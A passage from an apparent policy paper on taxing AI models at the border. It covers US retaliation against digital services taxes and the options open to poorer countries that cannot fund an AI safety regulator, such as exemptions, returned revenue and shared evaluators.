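A country whose developers pay the charge may retaliate against the importing country instead of copying its policy. American opposition to digital services taxes is the closest precedent. These taxes fall mostly on American companies because they apply to the largest technology firms. The Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR) investigated several of the taxes under Section 301, a law that allows tariffs against unfair foreign practices.

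| Countries | American response | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| France | Announced tariffs of 25% on $1.3 billion of goods in July 2020 | Suspended them in January 2021 before they took effect; France kept its tax |
| Austria, India, Italy, Spain, Turkey and the UK | Announced tariffs of 25% on about $2.1 billion of goods in June 2021 and suspended them at once | Dropped them that November after negotiations; India later repealed its levies, while the others kept theirs |
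| Canada | President Trump broke off trade talks on 27 June 2025 | Canada withdrew its tax two days later, just before the first payments were due |

On 26 June 2026 Trump went further, threatening a 100% tariff on all goods from any country that taxed American companies' digital services, regardless of its trade deals. Xinhua's *Trump vows 100-pct tariff on countries imposing digital services tax* (2026) reports that more than a dozen countries already had such taxes and that Trump aimed the threat at European governments considering new ones.

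American law makes that threat harder to carry out. In February 2026 the Supreme Court struck down tariffs that Trump had imposed under emergency powers, and the replacement tariffs could last only 150 days. But Section 301 remains available, and USTR (2026) used it in November against 14 economies in a dispute about excess manufacturing capacity.

The cases suggest that retaliation works best against a country that depends heavily on the American market. Canada, which sends about three-quarters of its goods exports to the United States, gave in at once, while France and Britain kept their taxes. For a smaller importer, the revenue from an AI charge might not justify the risk. If it collected 16 million dollars a year on each of ten American models, it would raise 160 million. An American tariff of 1% on 20 billion dollars of its exports would cost 200 million, although American buyers might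 bear much of that.

A credit makes the charge easier to defend. The importer can say that its own developers pay the same tax and that the United States can keep the money by taxing the same risk. This argument is weak if the importer has no large developers, because nearly all the revenue will come from American and Chinese companies. Offering a credit also does not guarantee that the importer will avoid a trade dispute. In their 2021 settlement with the United States, Austria, France, Italy, Spain and the UK agreed to credit part of their digital taxes against a planned global tax on the largest multinationals, but the global tax never took effect.

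Several importers acting together would be harder to punish. They would also increase the share of sales that face a charge, which would strengthen the incentive to tax at home.

### Countries that cannot afford a regulator

A government needs money and expertise to respond to a border charge. Bahí and colleagues found CBAM's effect mostly in high- and upper-middle-income countries, and Bruegel's *The European Union is exporting carbon pricing through trade* (2026) concludes that lower-income countries "have barely responded". The Sustainable Global Supply Chains Report's *The EU’s Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism (CBAM)* (2025) describes resentment in India, South Africa and other countries, which object that the EU imposes its own carbon price on them unilaterally. A country's ability to adapt depends on cheap capital, energy and capable institutions.

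The problem could be worse for AI, because a safety regulator has high fixed costs. Suppose a poor country exports only one model, the size of Falcon 180B, the Emirati model mentioned earlier, and its developer owes a border charge of about 600,000 dollars. A regulator able to test advanced models might cost 5 million dollars a year, so the country would lose money by setting one up even if the importing country waived the entire charge. Without a regulator, the developer would pay the full charge however careful it was, unless it could prove its own safeguards.

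One remedy is an exemption. For carbon, Fischer and Mehling would relax the rules for the 44 countries the United Nations classes as least developed, which have about 14% of the world's people but only about 1.1% of its carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels and industry. They also discuss proposals to count a poor country's low carbon price as a full one, so that 20 euros a tonne might satisfy a charge of 80. But a single AI model from a poor country can be as dangerous as one from a rich country, and a large developer could move to a poor country to get the discount. If a fully exported model would otherwise owe 64 million dollars, cutting the charge to a quarter would save the developer 48 million. Exempting all models below a certain size, including domestic ones, would help small developers without creating that loophole, but the importer would have to lower the threshold if small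 models became dangerous.

The importing country could also collect the charge and return the money to the exporting country to pay for safety inspectors. Fischer and Mehling make a related argument about fairness, since CBAM moves money from poorer countries to the EU while rich countries are promising them climate finance. But a government that gets the money back regardless has less reason to pass a safety law, so the importing country would have to pay only for agreed steps, such as hiring inspectors. Importing countries may also prefer to keep the money. The European Commission's proposal to revise CBAM, as EU governments amended it in March 2026, includes a promise of financial support to partner countries, but only within existing budget limits. Patnaik and colleagues note that some CBAM revenue may go to European producers.

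Poorer countries could also share evaluators. If ten countries split the 5 million dollar cost, each would pay 500,000, slightly less than the charge on one small model. Bruegel calls for technical assistance with carbon pricing, and the certification plan by Trager and colleagues would let small countries ask an international body to inspect their companies. But evaluators cannot stop the release of a dangerous model they find, so each country would still need a law to enforce their findings and officials willing to act on them. If the importer paid for the evaluators, developers might suspect them of passing on trade secrets, so the participating countries would need some control over which evaluators were hired and what they disclosed.
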